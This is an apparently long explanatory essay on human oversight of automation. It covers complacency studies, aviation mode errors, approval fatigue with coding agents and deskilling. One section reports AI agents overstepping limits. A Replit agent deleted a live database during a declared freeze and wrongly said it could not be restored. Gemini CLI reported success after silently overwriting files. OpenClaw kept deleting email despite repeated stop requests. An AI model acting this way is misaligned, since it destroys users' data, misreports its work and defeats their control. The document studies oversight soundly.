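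Workload had no effect on reliance in any of the experiments, which is surprising because people are usually given automation when they are too busy to manage without it. Reliability and task complexity strongly affected reliance, and fatigue and learning also affected it.

Two of Riley's experiments tested university students and two tested airline pilots. The students preferred manual control and quickly stopped using the automation when it failed. More than a third of the pilots kept using it throughout the periods of failure. When Riley made the consequences of errors more serious, the pilots relied on the automation less after it had failed for the second time.

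The most likely explanation is habit. Airline pilots spend their careers with automation that seldom fails, and leaving it on is usually the right choice. But the students and the pilots must also have differed in age and in experience with computer games, so flying may not have caused the difference. The comparison still shows that people with professional experience of automation can keep relying on it after it stops working.

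People also differed widely within each group. Each person seemed to follow a fairly simple strategy based on a few factors, but those factors varied from person to person. One user might give up on an assistant after a single bad error, while another might judge it by how hard the task looks. An average trust rating would describe neither user well, and an alert designed for one might be useless to the other.

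### Steady machines and missed faults

Riley's participants decided whether to use the automation. *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes an experiment in which participants had to use it, and researchers measured how well they monitored it. In a simple flight simulation, 24 adults did three jobs at once. They did two by hand, keeping a target centered with a joystick and moving fuel between tanks. The third was to monitor software that watched four gauges and corrected any that drifted. When the software missed a fault, the participant had ten seconds to notice it and press a key.

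For some participants, the software caught the same number of the 16 faults in every ten-minute block, either 14 (87.5 percent) or 9 (56.25 percent). For the others, its reliability alternated between these two levels from one block to the next.

At first, both groups caught similar shares of the faults the automation missed. People with variable automation caught more than 80 percent of them after the fourth block, while those with constant automation caught about a third on average. In the last 20 minutes the researchers switched the automation off without warning. The constant group improved but never caught up with the variable group.

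In the journal version that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993, people detected faults very efficiently when watching the gauges was their only task, whether or not the software's reliability varied. They became complacent only when they had other work to do. This is compatible with Riley's result, because being busy may not make people more likely to switch automation on, but it does seem to make them worse at watching it once it is running.

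Moray later objected that missing a fault does not prove complacency. Someone with three tasks has to divide their attention, and it is sensible to look less often at a gauge that rarely needs intervention. To show that people check too little, a researcher first has to work out how much checking would be right. The objection is somewhat persuasive here because participants were told to focus on the joystick and the fuel.

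One result counts against it, though. The software that missed seven faults every ten minutes needed much closer checking than the software that missed two, yet the people using them did about equally well. They seem to have formed an early view of the software and kept it. The groups were small, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but nothing suggests that people adjusted their checking to how often the software missed faults.

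If people stop watching because the job never varies, varying it might help. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996), Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this idea with the same kind of simulation, in three 30-minute sessions. Participants were poor at catching the software's misses for the first 40 minutes. Then, in the middle of the second session, the researchers had some of them manage the gauges by hand for ten minutes before the software took over again. Those participants afterward caught significantly more misses than people whose software had stayed on throughout. The manual period also helped when the researchers gave it only to people who had been monitoring badly.

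Short periods of manual work also seem to do little harm to performance. In another experiment in the 1992 report, participants switched between automatic and manual control every ten minutes and showed no lasting loss of performance when they took a task back. But these experiments were limited to a single day in the laboratory or a few short sessions, so they don't show how often someone who supervises a machine for years would need to do the job by hand.

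### Missed events and wrong advice

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick separated the two sides of automation bias in a 1999 experiment. Students flew simple simulated flights, some with a computer that alerted them when an event needed a response and some with only the ordinary instruments. The researchers told the students that the instruments were always right but the computer was not.

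Students using the computer missed 41 percent of the events it failed to mention, while students without it missed 3 percent of the same events. When the instruments contradicted the computer's advice, students followed the advice about 65 percent of the time. So students with a fairly reliable assistant did worse than students without one when it failed. These figures don't measure the assistant's overall effect, because it also helped with the many events it got right.

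Professional pilots made similar mistakes. In a simulator study that Mosier, Skitka and colleagues published in 1998, an automated message falsely reported an engine fire while other indications were normal. Pilots shut down the engine, although they said before or after the simulation that a message alone would not be enough. Many also remembered seeing other signs of fire that had not been there. A pilot who falsely remembers confirming a warning will not report skipping the check, so interviews after an accident may understate how often pilots rely on a warning alone.

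The researchers then tried several remedies:

- **Accountability.** Students made fewer errors when they expected to justify their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. Making them accountable for something else, such as speed, did not help. Imposed accountability made no difference to the professional pilots, although pilots who already felt responsible for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors.
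- **A second person.** Two-person crews missed as many events and followed as much wrong advice as people working alone.
- **Training about the bias.** Teaching people about automation bias reduced how often they followed wrong advice, but they still missed events when the machine was silent.

In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested whether exposing people to an automated assistant's errors during training makes them check its advice more carefully. They gave 24 people an assistant that diagnosed faults in a simulated industrial plant. Some saw wrong diagnoses during training, while others were only told that the assistant could be wrong. Those who had seen errors later checked significantly more of the evidence before accepting a diagnosis, though some participants still accepted a false one.

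The result for pairs is the most awkward for organizations, because they often respond to a mistake by adding a second reviewer. Two reviewers are much better than one if they miss different things. If each independently missed 41 percent of events, about 17 percent would get past both. But two people who wait for the same machine to alert them will tend to miss the same events, and each may assume the other is watching.

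### What happens as errors become rarer

These experiments included failures every few minutes. More reliable machines fail less often, which gives the reviewer less practice at noticing failures and more reason to stop looking. The number of undetected faults is the total number of faults multiplied by the share the reviewer misses, so a more reliable machine can in principle leave more faults undetected. The detection rates below are illustrative.

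| Faults per 1,000 reviews | Average reviews per fault | Share the reviewer catches | Faults that slip through | Average reviews per catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 50 | 80% | 4 | about 63 |
| 10 | 100 | 40% | 6 | 250 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% | 0.9 | 10,000 |

From the first row to the second, the machine makes half as many errors, but more get through because the reviewer misses 60 percent of them instead of 20 percent. In the last row, the machine has improved so much that fewer errors get through, even though the reviewer catches almost none.

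This effect is limited. A reviewer who misses one fault in five can at worst come to miss all of them, which is five times as many. If the machine's error rate falls by more than a factor of five, fewer faults will go undetected even if the reviewer stops checking.

Real detection rates may also fall more slowly than in the table. In a 2005 experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as airport staff search bags. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did. In 1,000 pictures, that is 35 missed tools in the first case and 3 in the second, because the first case has 500 tools to find and the second has only 10.

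Reviewers can also overestimate a machine's reliability because they don't see the errors they miss. In the second row of the table, the machine makes an error once every 100 reviews, but the reviewer notices one only once every 250. Anyone who judges the machine by the errors they have caught will think it two and a half times as reliable as it is, and may check it even less. In the last row, someone doing 50 reviews a day would catch an error about once every 200 working days.

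The main weakness of the arithmetic is that it gives all faults equal weight. A hundred formatting errors matter less than one deleted database, and a machine that no longer makes small errors may still make a large one. The small errors were also useful because reviewers who kept seeing them remembered to check.

### Looking closely at the wrong thing

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, tested whether people notice errors in a coding agent's work. They gave 36 people who knew at least basic Python six short tasks each. In every task the agent wrote a function, and the participant could question the agent and read, edit or test the function before handing it over.

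The researchers controlled the code that the agent produced in six tasks. In two tasks the code was correct. In another two it had a visible defect, which made an automatic check fail and display a comment explaining the problem. In the remaining two it had a silent defect, which broke a less obvious requirement but passed the check. Participants knew that the check covered only basic functions.

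Participants readily identified the visible defects, which were hard to ignore because they could not hand over a task until the check passed. They found and fixed the silent defect in only 28 of 71 tasks (39 percent). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they missed it (79 percent), they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5. On average, they were almost as confident when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it.

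Laziness does not explain the misses. By following what participants did in each task, the researchers found where the checking went wrong.

| What participants did | Tasks with a silent defect |
|---|---|
| All tasks | 71 |
| Checked something beyond the automatic check | 65 |
| Checked a risk related to the requirements | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
| Recognized the defect | 30 |
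| Fixed it | 26 |

Participants fixed two more defects in other ways. They most often failed by checking something that was not relevant to the defect. In one task the agent had to add up a customer's charges, and its code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the supplied example again, or asking the agent to check its work, might not reveal this. Entering a charge and an equal refund would, because the balance should then be zero. In five tasks participants produced this kind of evidence but did not realize what it meant, a mistake similar to the one Skitka's students made with their instruments.

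More skilled programmers fixed more of the silent defects: beginners fixed 17 percent, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Time spent on a task was a better sign of good oversight than confidence. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they recognized the defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it.

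After the first three tasks, participants saw how well their solutions had performed. They fixed 28 percent of the silent defects in the first round and 51 percent in the second. They did not check more often, but they recognized more of the defects. Bahner's participants benefited similarly from experiencing failures in training. Practice with the tasks may explain part of the improvement.

A single visible failure had a much briefer effect, if it had one at all. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible one, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. If it holds up, one correct task is enough to undo the caution that a visible failure produces. Lee and Moray's operators recovered their trust more slowly, but they had watched a pump fail in a plant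 they were running themselves.

The experiment has the usual limits of a laboratory study. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice*, complain that most controlled research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks, so it reveals little about how people oversee agents at work. One of Dissanayake's participants admitted to making less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. A developer whose own product is at stake might look harder. On the other hand, real defects may be harder to catch, because they are rarer and sit in much more code. In the experiment, a third of the tasks contained a silent defect, and the functions were short. Participants fixed one defect 75 percent of the time and another only 8 percent, so the overall figure of 39 percent depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose.

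Better displays may not solve the problem. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three user studies of an agent that operates a computer to answer questions. People who saw the usual long list of the agent's steps missed small errors that had large effects. A new interface showed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not change meaningfully. An agent that states how it interpreted a request may likewise make users feel better informed without making them better at spotting mistakes.

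### Approving 97 percent of requests

Approval prompts call for much quicker and far more frequent judgments than reviewing finished code does. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, accepted 93 percent of prompts. It described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. By August 2026 the figure was 97 percent, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

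A high approval rate does not prove that people are careless. If 97 percent of requests are harmless, a perfect reviewer would approve 97 percent of them. Anthropic contrasts the approval rate with the 39 percent of plans that users reject, and takes the difference as a sign that users examine plans more closely. They probably do, but they also reject plans because they prefer another approach or have thought of something to add, and they have few such reasons to reject a request to list the files in a folder.

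Measuring attention requires knowing which requests deserve a refusal. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for what they understood to be a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one approval prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. An automated check, in which another model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

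Testers refused about 17 percent of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Complacency research would predict this decline, but it matters less than the low starting point. Even without any fatigue, testers would have approved about 83 percent of dangerous commands.

Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing approval prompts with the automated check for many of its customers, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also worked in an environment set up for the study, where a bad command could not harm their own files. People protecting their own work would probably refuse more of these commands, but they would have to refuse several times as many to catch even half.

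Data from real sessions support the same conclusion, but less strongly. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3 percent of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with the automated check. Users choose their setting and may choose differently for risky jobs, so the check may not account for the whole difference.

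Many users have stopped answering most of the prompts. By June 2026, about half of active command-line users had written a rule that let some commands run without a prompt. Rules that explicitly or effectively allowed any command were common. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off.

Turning the prompts off is understandable when they appear too often, but it is harder to reverse than inattention. A user who has allowed every command never sees the alarming one that a tired reviewer might still notice.

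### Watching instead of approving

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) followed Claude Code users as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions. By about 750 sessions, this had risen to more than 40 percent. Users also interrupted the agent more over a similar period, from 5 percent of turns (stretches of work from when the agent starts until it stops) among those with around 10 sessions to about 9 percent among more experienced users. These figures may simply show that experienced users oversee agents differently.

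Experienced users are presumably still paying attention, since they do not interrupt agents less often. Anthropic suggests that they have moved from approving each step to letting the agent work and stepping in when something goes wrong. Approving 50 harmless commands uses up attention that might be better given to the one result that looks odd.

This reading is reasonable, but the interruption rate is weak evidence for it. Someone who approves every step can stop the agent by refusing the next request, so they have little need to interrupt. When they switch to automatic approval, interruptions should rise even if their attention stays the same or falls somewhat. Experienced users are also the ones who liked the product enough to stay, and they may have differed from other new users from the start.

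Many interruptions have little to do with catching errors. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason, at 32 percent, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17 percent came when the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. If the same proportions hold for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or correct the agent in about 3 turns out of 100. Nobody can tell whether that is vigilant or negligent without knowing how many turns needed a correction.

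The length of the work matters too. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But by early January 2026 the longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes, and few people will watch a screen for that long. Some of the 12 regular AI users whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed before their experiment said they did something else while the agent worked, and one of them watched videos.

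Stepping in when needed also requires users to notice the need. This should work well when an agent is visibly stuck, editing the wrong file or heading toward an obviously bad result. It offers little protection against a silent defect, where the agent finishes promptly, the tests pass and the user sees no sign of a problem. Knowledge of programming helped Dissanayake's participants find such defects, but experience with agents did not. This suggests long-term users may learn how agents tend to behave without getting better at judging what they produce.

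Researchers could settle much of this by planting mistakes in agents' work. Anthropic's test of its prompts changed only the text that people saw, so it put nobody's files at risk. In a similar test, researchers could recruit consenting users who let their agents run freely, add a harmless but recognizable mistake to each agent's work, and count how many users stepped in before the agent finished. They could also tell users afterward what they had missed, which can't be learned from a 97 percent approval rate or a 9 percent interruption rate.

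## Why did automation surprise trained crews, and do AI agents do the same?

An automation surprise happens when a system does something its operator did not expect and often did not notice at first. The system may be working exactly as its designers intended. The surprise often comes from a setting that the crew forgot or the system changed by itself.

### One number, two rates of descent

In engineering, a mode is a setting that determines what a machine does with a given input, as caps lock does on a keyboard, and flying an aircraft in the wrong mode can be fatal.

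On early Airbus A320s, pilots could set a descent by dialing a number into a window that showed either an angle or a vertical speed, depending on the mode. In angle mode, 3.3 meant a slope of 3.3 degrees, which is a descent of about 850 feet a minute at 145 knots. In vertical speed mode, the same digits meant 3,300 feet a minute, almost four times as fast. In January 1992, an A320 approaching Strasbourg descended at about the faster rate and hit a mountain, killing 87 people. Zacharias, in *Autonomous Horizons*, a briefing he gave as the US Air Force's chief scientist, attributes the crash to the pilots confusing the two modes. That explanation is likely but not certain, because neither pilot survived to confirm it.

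Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, use "mode error" for an action that would be right in one mode but is wrong in the current one. They point out that "two thousand five hundred feet" and "two-point-five degrees" sound very different when pilots say them but looked almost the same on the display.

An autopilot's mode can also change without a direct command from the pilot. In one account of the 1990 crash of an A320 at Bangalore, the pilot selected a lower altitude on the control panel. Normally the aircraft would not have acted on this until the pilot also pulled the knob. But it was within 200 feet of its previous target altitude, where selecting a lower one was enough to start an "open descent", in which the engines idle and the aircraft keeps up its speed by losing height. The crew discovered this ten seconds before impact, too late for the engines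 to regain the thrust needed to prevent the crash.

The Bangalore pilots had also turned off only one of their two flight directors, the displays that guide a pilot's steering. Because the second one was still on, the automatic throttle left the engines at idle. Turning both off would have made it go back to holding the chosen speed.

Such partial disengagement is a risk in any flight management system because it does several jobs at once. Pilots of a Boeing 737-300 type a route into one unit and make quick changes on another. The autopilot steers, and the autothrottle moves the throttles. A pilot who takes over one job leaves the others running, perhaps toward a target the crew entered an hour earlier. Sarter and Woods found that pilots had more trouble moving between these partial levels of automation than switching from fully automatic to manual flight.

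### Aborting a takeoff at 40 knots

Nadine Sarter and David Woods, then at Ohio State University, first sent a survey about automation surprises to 887 pilots who flew the 737-300 for one airline, and 135 replied. About two-thirds of those who replied agreed that the automation still did things that surprised them, and 45 percent said they did not understand some of its modes and features. Pilots with a surprise to report may have been more likely to reply, so the percentages could be too high for the airline as a whole.

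In one report, a crew had planned to cruise at 31,000 feet, but controllers stopped their climb at 29,000. Nobody changed the cruise altitude in the computer, so the aircraft didn't start descending at the point shown on the display. By the time the crew worked out why, their speed had dropped from 280 to 190 knots. When they started the descent, the computer put the aircraft into a 6,000-foot-per-minute descent to get back to its planned path, which set off an air traffic control alert.

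Sarter and Woods then watched ten crews learn to fly the 737-300. The crews soon mastered the routine procedures, but late in training many still had trouble in situations they had not practiced.

In the main experiment, 20 airline pilots each flew a simulated hour from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen averaged about 1,000 hours in this kind of cockpit, and six were finishing their training. Just before takeoff, the researchers asked the pilots how they would abort it at 40 knots. At that speed, a pilot has to disconnect the autothrottle first. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle is in a mode that pushes the throttles toward takeoff power, and it will push them forward again if the pilot pulls them back and lets go. Above 64 knots, the mode changes and the throttles stay where the pilot puts them.

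| Task | Result among 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| Abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 did not mention disconnecting the autothrottle |
| Name the mode labels expected during takeoff | 5 named both of the important ones |
| Leave the automatic approach mode | 3 knew all three ways; 7 knew none |
| Say when the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude |

One of the four pilots who answered the takeoff question correctly did not know why the answer was right. When the researchers mentioned the autothrottle, three who had answered incorrectly realized what they had missed, and two said they would hold the throttles back by hand. That might have worked, because the pilots were only describing a procedure, and in a real takeoff they might have felt the throttles move and resisted. Sarter and Woods doubted that pilots who did not understand the system would be ready to resist.

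Fewer than six of the 20 pilots had difficulty with any of the routine tasks. The researchers had built the flight around known trouble spots, so the results show which situations pilots misunderstood but not how often surprises happen in regular service. Experienced pilots made some mistakes less often. Five of the six trainees entered a new target at least once but forgot to activate the mode needed to reach it, compared with two of the 14 experienced pilots. Several pilots said afterward that they had never realized they had a gap in their knowledge.

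In a later study, from 2000, Sarter and Woods tested pilots in a full simulation of the more heavily automated A320. Mode errors and surprises still occurred. The automation's greater independence also seemed to create more opportunities for pilots to step in too late, or not at all, when it did something undesirable.

### Looking at the label

Airliners display their current modes as short text labels above the main flight instruments. A pilot who reads them should, in principle, not be surprised. In 2007, Sarter and colleagues tested whether pilots read the labels by tracking the eyes of 20 experienced Boeing 747-400 pilots during a one-hour simulated flight. The pilots looked at basic information such as speed and altitude far more than at the labels. They often did not check that a mode they had selected was active, and often missed automatic mode changes.

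The researchers also displayed some labels that were meaningless or did not fit the situation. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reports that a number of pilots looked straight at these labels without showing surprise or responding. Some may have noticed and kept quiet, but a pilot who understood that a label made no sense would probably have questioned it.

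Eye tracking can also underestimate what people are aware of. Mumaw and Billman note in *Limitations on the use of eye-tracking data to understand operator awareness* that people can be aware of information they have not looked at directly. This is more likely with a large shape or a change in engine noise than with a small text label.

Where pilots look can still affect how soon they notice a problem. In one experiment in Sarter's review, the two pilots' airspeed displays slowly drifted apart. Crews that spent more time checking the other pilot's display discovered the problem sooner. Only six crews took part, but the result makes sense because neither display alone would have revealed the disagreement.

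### Why crews lost track

In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) argue that surprises are most likely when automation acts without a new instruction, gives weak feedback and works in ways its users only partly understand. Hidden links between subsystems make these problems worse.

A crash at Nagoya, Japan, shows how much control the automation could have over an aircraft. According to Zacharias, the autopilot of a China Airlines A300 was flying a go-around, the climb after an abandoned landing, while the crew tried to continue the descent. The autopilot moved the trim fully nose-up, and the aircraft pitched up, stalled and crashed.

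On the 737-300, pilots who entered a slower cruise speed on one page of the computer expected it to apply to the descent as well. But the descent page kept its old, higher speed, so the aircraft sped up as it started down. Both entries were correct by the computer's rules, and the crew could not see the conflict without opening the descent page.

Crews got weak feedback even when all the data were on display. When Sarter and Woods cut off the signal that guides an aircraft down to the runway, the signal's symbols disappeared from the main display. Some pilots took several minutes to notice, although they were looking at that display. A missing symbol is easy to overlook because nothing new appears.

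Woods and Sarter found that crews usually discovered a misunderstanding from the aircraft's odd behavior, such as flying through its target altitude, rather than from the displays. This left them less time to recover and few chances to learn. Airlines taught a basic set of modes and left pilots to pick up the rest on the job, where most stuck to the few they knew well, so their misunderstandings could stay hidden for years until an unusual flight exposed them.

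Some in the industry blamed the pilots. Woods and Sarter quote a 1997 paper by La Burthe that attributes crashes of "trouble free aircraft" to "clear misuse of automation". They reject the choice between bad pilots and bad automation. In their experiment, 16 of 20 trained pilots left out the same step, which is hard to explain by individual carelessness. But Woods and Sarter also report that most such misunderstandings end harmlessly, often because the crew's skill makes up for the design.

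The aircrew at the 1994 workshop had set two conditions for an electronic crew member: no surprises, and the crew always in charge. According to Wright Laboratory's summary, they also did not want to become "tag along button pushers". A system can leave the crew in charge and still surprise them, as happened at Bangalore, where the pilots had full authority over their aircraft until it crashed.

### Air France 447

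On June 1, 2009, an Air France A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet between Rio de Janeiro and Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure its airspeed. The plane fell into the Atlantic within four and a half minutes, killing all 228 people aboard, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

The flight computers rejected the bad data, disconnected the autopilot and autothrottle, and switched to a control mode with fewer protections. Normally the computers stopped the aircraft from stalling however hard the pilot pulled back on the stick, but in the new mode the same pull could stall it.

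The official account of Air France Flight 447 is the *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) by BEA, France's civil aviation safety investigators. The recorded airspeeds were wrong for less than a minute, but in that time the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up and the aircraft climbed steeply. FlightGlobal quotes the investigators as attributing his strong reaction to "the startle effect and the emotional shock at the autopilot disconnection". Neither copilot had been trained to fly the jet by hand at high altitude, according to AVweb's *Air France Flight 447 Final Report*. They did not call for the unreliable-airspeed procedure, and they did not recognize the stall even though a stall warning sounded for 54 seconds.

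After that, the feedback became misleading. The stall warning relied on sensors whose readings the computers ignored when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, so it stopped while the aircraft was still deep in the stall. Lowering the nose was the right response, but when the pilot did so, the speed rose and the warning started again. A pilot who didn't know about the 60-knot cutoff could easily have concluded that lowering the nose was causing the problem.

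The accident combined all the causes that Woods and Sarter had described. The computers determined when the crew had to take over, and a single fault in the airspeed readings affected the autopilot, the stall protection and the stall warning. The crew poorly understood what had changed, and the investigators criticized the lack of a clear message that the airspeed readings were inconsistent. A sudden handover makes such an accident more likely but not inevitable. The investigators also examined earlier flights that had lost their airspeed readings at high altitude, and those crews kept control.

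In 1998, Woods and Sarter warned of a "bumpy transfer of control", in which automation silently compensates for a growing problem and then leaves it to an unprepared crew. They proposed warning the crew earlier and in stages. This would have helped less on Air France 447, where the speed readings failed within seconds. A plain statement of what had failed and which protections were gone would probably have helped that crew more.

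### Three agents that went too far

Three incidents from 2025 and 2026 show that AI agents can surprise their users in similar ways. Most of the details come from the users, who published screenshots, logs or running accounts.

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, who runs a community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with an agent from the company Replit. He declared a freeze, telling the agent to change nothing without permission. The agent then deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives. The freeze was only an instruction in the conversation, with no setting to enforce it, so the screen could not show him whether it was in effect, and he found out only after the data was gone. The agent told him he couldn't restore the database, but he tried and succeeded.

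The same month, product manager Anuraag Gupta asked Gemini CLI, Google's command-line agent, to move some files into a new folder. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had worked. On Windows, a command to move a file into a folder that doesn't exist can rename the file instead. Each file therefore got the same name as the one before and replaced it. The agent reported success, and Gupta discovered the problem only when he looked for the new folder and could not find it.

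In February 2026 Summer Yue, who directs research at Meta on making AI do what people intend, asked the open-source agent OpenClaw to go through her email and suggest messages to archive or delete, but to take no action until she agreed. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox. Her real inbox was so large that the software had to compress its record of the conversation into a summary, and she reported that her instruction to wait was lost in the process. The agent started deleting messages. Yue saw this on her phone and told it several times to stop, but it continued until she ran to the computer and shut it down.

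Lemkin and Gupta, like the airline crews, discovered the problem from the results. Yue saw it happening but had no working way to stop it from where she was. Seven of the 20 pilots in the 1993 report knew no way to leave the approach mode, so they would have had a similar problem. Some pilots in the survey had actually been in that position, and one crew had finally turned off all the automatic flight systems.

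We can't tell from three incidents how often agents do this, and dramatic failures get the most publicity. But the incidents are consistent with the finding by Tang and colleagues that breaking an explicit instruction was the most common failure in coding sessions.

### What counts as a mode in an agent

An agent's response to a request can depend on several things the user may not have in mind:

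| What can change unnoticed | How the same request can end differently |
|---|---|
| Permission setting | "Clear out the old records" produces a proposal in one setting and a deletion in another |
| Context, the text the model receives | The agent stops waiting for approval after a summary drops that rule |
| Model version | A prompt that worked for months produces something else after an update |
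| Sub-agents, which the main agent starts for parts of a job | A sub-agent works without limits that the user gave only to the main agent |
| State of the computer | A "move" command overwrites files because a folder is missing |

The permission setting is closest to a cockpit mode. It has a few exact values, and the harness keeps track of it, but the user can forget it. Someone who turned on automatic approval for a harmless job in the morning may give the agent a riskier job in the afternoon with automatic approval still on.

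Changing the model can greatly affect the results even when the user's wording stays the same. In 2023, Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou gave the March and June versions of GPT-4 the same programming problems. The share of answers that ran directly as code fell from 52 to 10 percent, largely because the later version added formatting marks around the code. People could ignore the marks, but software that fed the answers straight into another program could not. The study tested chatbots, not agents. Suppliers now often let customers stay on a fixed version, but the risk remains for users whose supplier updates the model automatically.

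Sub-agents create hidden links much like those between the pages of the flight computer. A user may tell the main agent to leave customer data alone, but a sub-agent may receive only the information the main agent passes on. The user often sees only a summary of the sub-agent's work.

In Gupta's case, the agent made the mode error. It gave the computer a command that would have been right if the folder had existed, but it did not check that the folder was there. A person watching the agent must then follow two sets of hidden states, the agent's and those of the systems it uses.

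### Announcing changes, previewing actions and undoing them

Woods and Sarter wanted cockpit displays to emphasize changes, show what the automation would do next and let pilots spot trouble at a glance. Similar displays would help with agents, but some of an agent's hidden states are harder to show.

Announcing a change works best for exact settings. A harness can report that automatic approval is on, that a new model version is in use or that it has just compressed the conversation. The eye-tracking results suggest that a small permanent label would do little good. A message would be better timed to appear when the change affects the next action, such as "Automatic approval is on, and this task includes deleting files."

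Lost instructions are harder to report because a summary that has dropped a rule doesn't show what is missing. The harness could store the user's standing rules separately and add them back word for word after every compression, but the model might still not follow them. Lemkin's freeze would have been safer as a database permission that the agent couldn't change. After the incident, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate test databases from live ones and add a mode for planning without changing code.

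A preview is useful only if it shows what will happen, not just the agent's plan. Gupta's agent could have accurately described its plan as moving the files into a new folder, but a trial run by the operating system would have shown every file ending up with the same name. Previews also need to be short because users have to read them. Even a clear display may not improve accuracy, the user studies of computer-operating agents suggest.

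Sarter and Woods considered a stricter arrangement in which every team member, human or machine, must agree to each input. They thought this would defeat the purpose of automation, which was to reduce the crew's work. Claude Code's users approve more than nine in ten of its permission prompts, which suggests that Sarter and Woods were right about routine actions. Requiring consent makes more sense for the few actions that are both harmful and permanent.

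For other actions, reversal is the most promising remedy. It is far easier in software, where a computer can keep a copy of a file, than in an aircraft that has already lost height. Reversal also helps with surprises that no display revealed, as long as the user eventually notices them. Lemkin recovered his database this way, although he had to disregard what the agent told him about recovering it. Users should be able to see for themselves which backups exist, and the agent should not have permission to delete them.

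An undo function can also surprise users by covering less than they expect. The checkpoints Anthropic added to Claude Code in September 2025 could restore files the agent had changed with its editing tools, but not files it had deleted or moved with a system command. A user who relied on "undo" without knowing this could lose data in much the same way as Gupta. No checkpoint can recall a sent email or a payment, so these actions need a delay or an approval beforehand.

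Agents also need a stop control that doesn't depend on the model. A pilot can disconnect the autopilot with a button on the control column, while Yue's messages were only more text for the model to process. A stop button should make the harness refuse all further actions, including those of sub-agents, and it should work from any device the user can command the agent from. The harness should then list what the agent finished, what it left half done and what the user can still undo. Otherwise the user, like the Air France crew, will suddenly be in control and unsure what has changed.

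## Does working through automation erode the skill to check it?

A clearer display could have shown the crew of Air France 447 what had failed, but they would still have needed the skill to fly the aircraft by hand. Automation may weaken such skills because it takes over the work through which people learn and practise them. Researchers call this deskilling, whether people lose a skill or never acquire it. Deskilling can make people worse at checking a machine's work as well as at taking over from it, because it is hard to spot mistakes in work they no longer know how to do.

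### Bainbridge's argument

Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, set out the problem in five pages. Bainbridge was a psychologist at University College London who wrote mainly about process industries, such as chemical plants, and took some examples from aircraft. Her central argument has four premises:

1. Designers automate the tasks they can specify. They leave the operator to watch the automation and take over when something abnormal happens.
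2. Taking over requires practiced control skills, knowledge of how the process behaves and an up-to-date picture of what it is doing.
3. People keep these abilities only by using them.
4. While the automation works, the operator hardly uses them.

If all four are true, operators are least prepared when they are most needed, and more reliable automation leaves them less prepared. Bainbridge therefore concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in operator training. Hawley also proposed investing in training as the remedy for Patriot crews.

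Her example of a control skill is changing a plant's output to a new level. An experienced operator gets there smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, overcorrects and sends the output swinging around the target. After months of only monitoring, a former expert may perform like a beginner. When the readings then look odd, this operator can't easily tell whether the plant has a fault or the last adjustment was a mistake.

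Having the operator monitor the plant and call an expert when something looks wrong does not solve the problem of eroding skill, because the expert also needs practice.

The premises about practice hold to varying degrees, though. Some skills fade in weeks and others last for decades, and an employer can add practice that the job no longer provides. Bainbridge cited little data on how fast skills fade, so she identified a risk without establishing its size.

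### Rusty, untrained or out of touch

Operators can be unprepared for different reasons, which call for different remedies. A veteran who ran the plant by hand for years may have lost the skill, and practice should bring it back. A newcomer who arrived after the automation may never have had it. Bainbridge reported a worry that automated plants were "riding on" the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have. Newcomers need to learn the job from the beginning, so a refresher course designed for veterans may not be enough.

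The third operator has the necessary skill but has not been following the process and doesn't know its current state. Bainbridge noted that manual operators came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. An operator who has to take over within seconds doesn't have that time.

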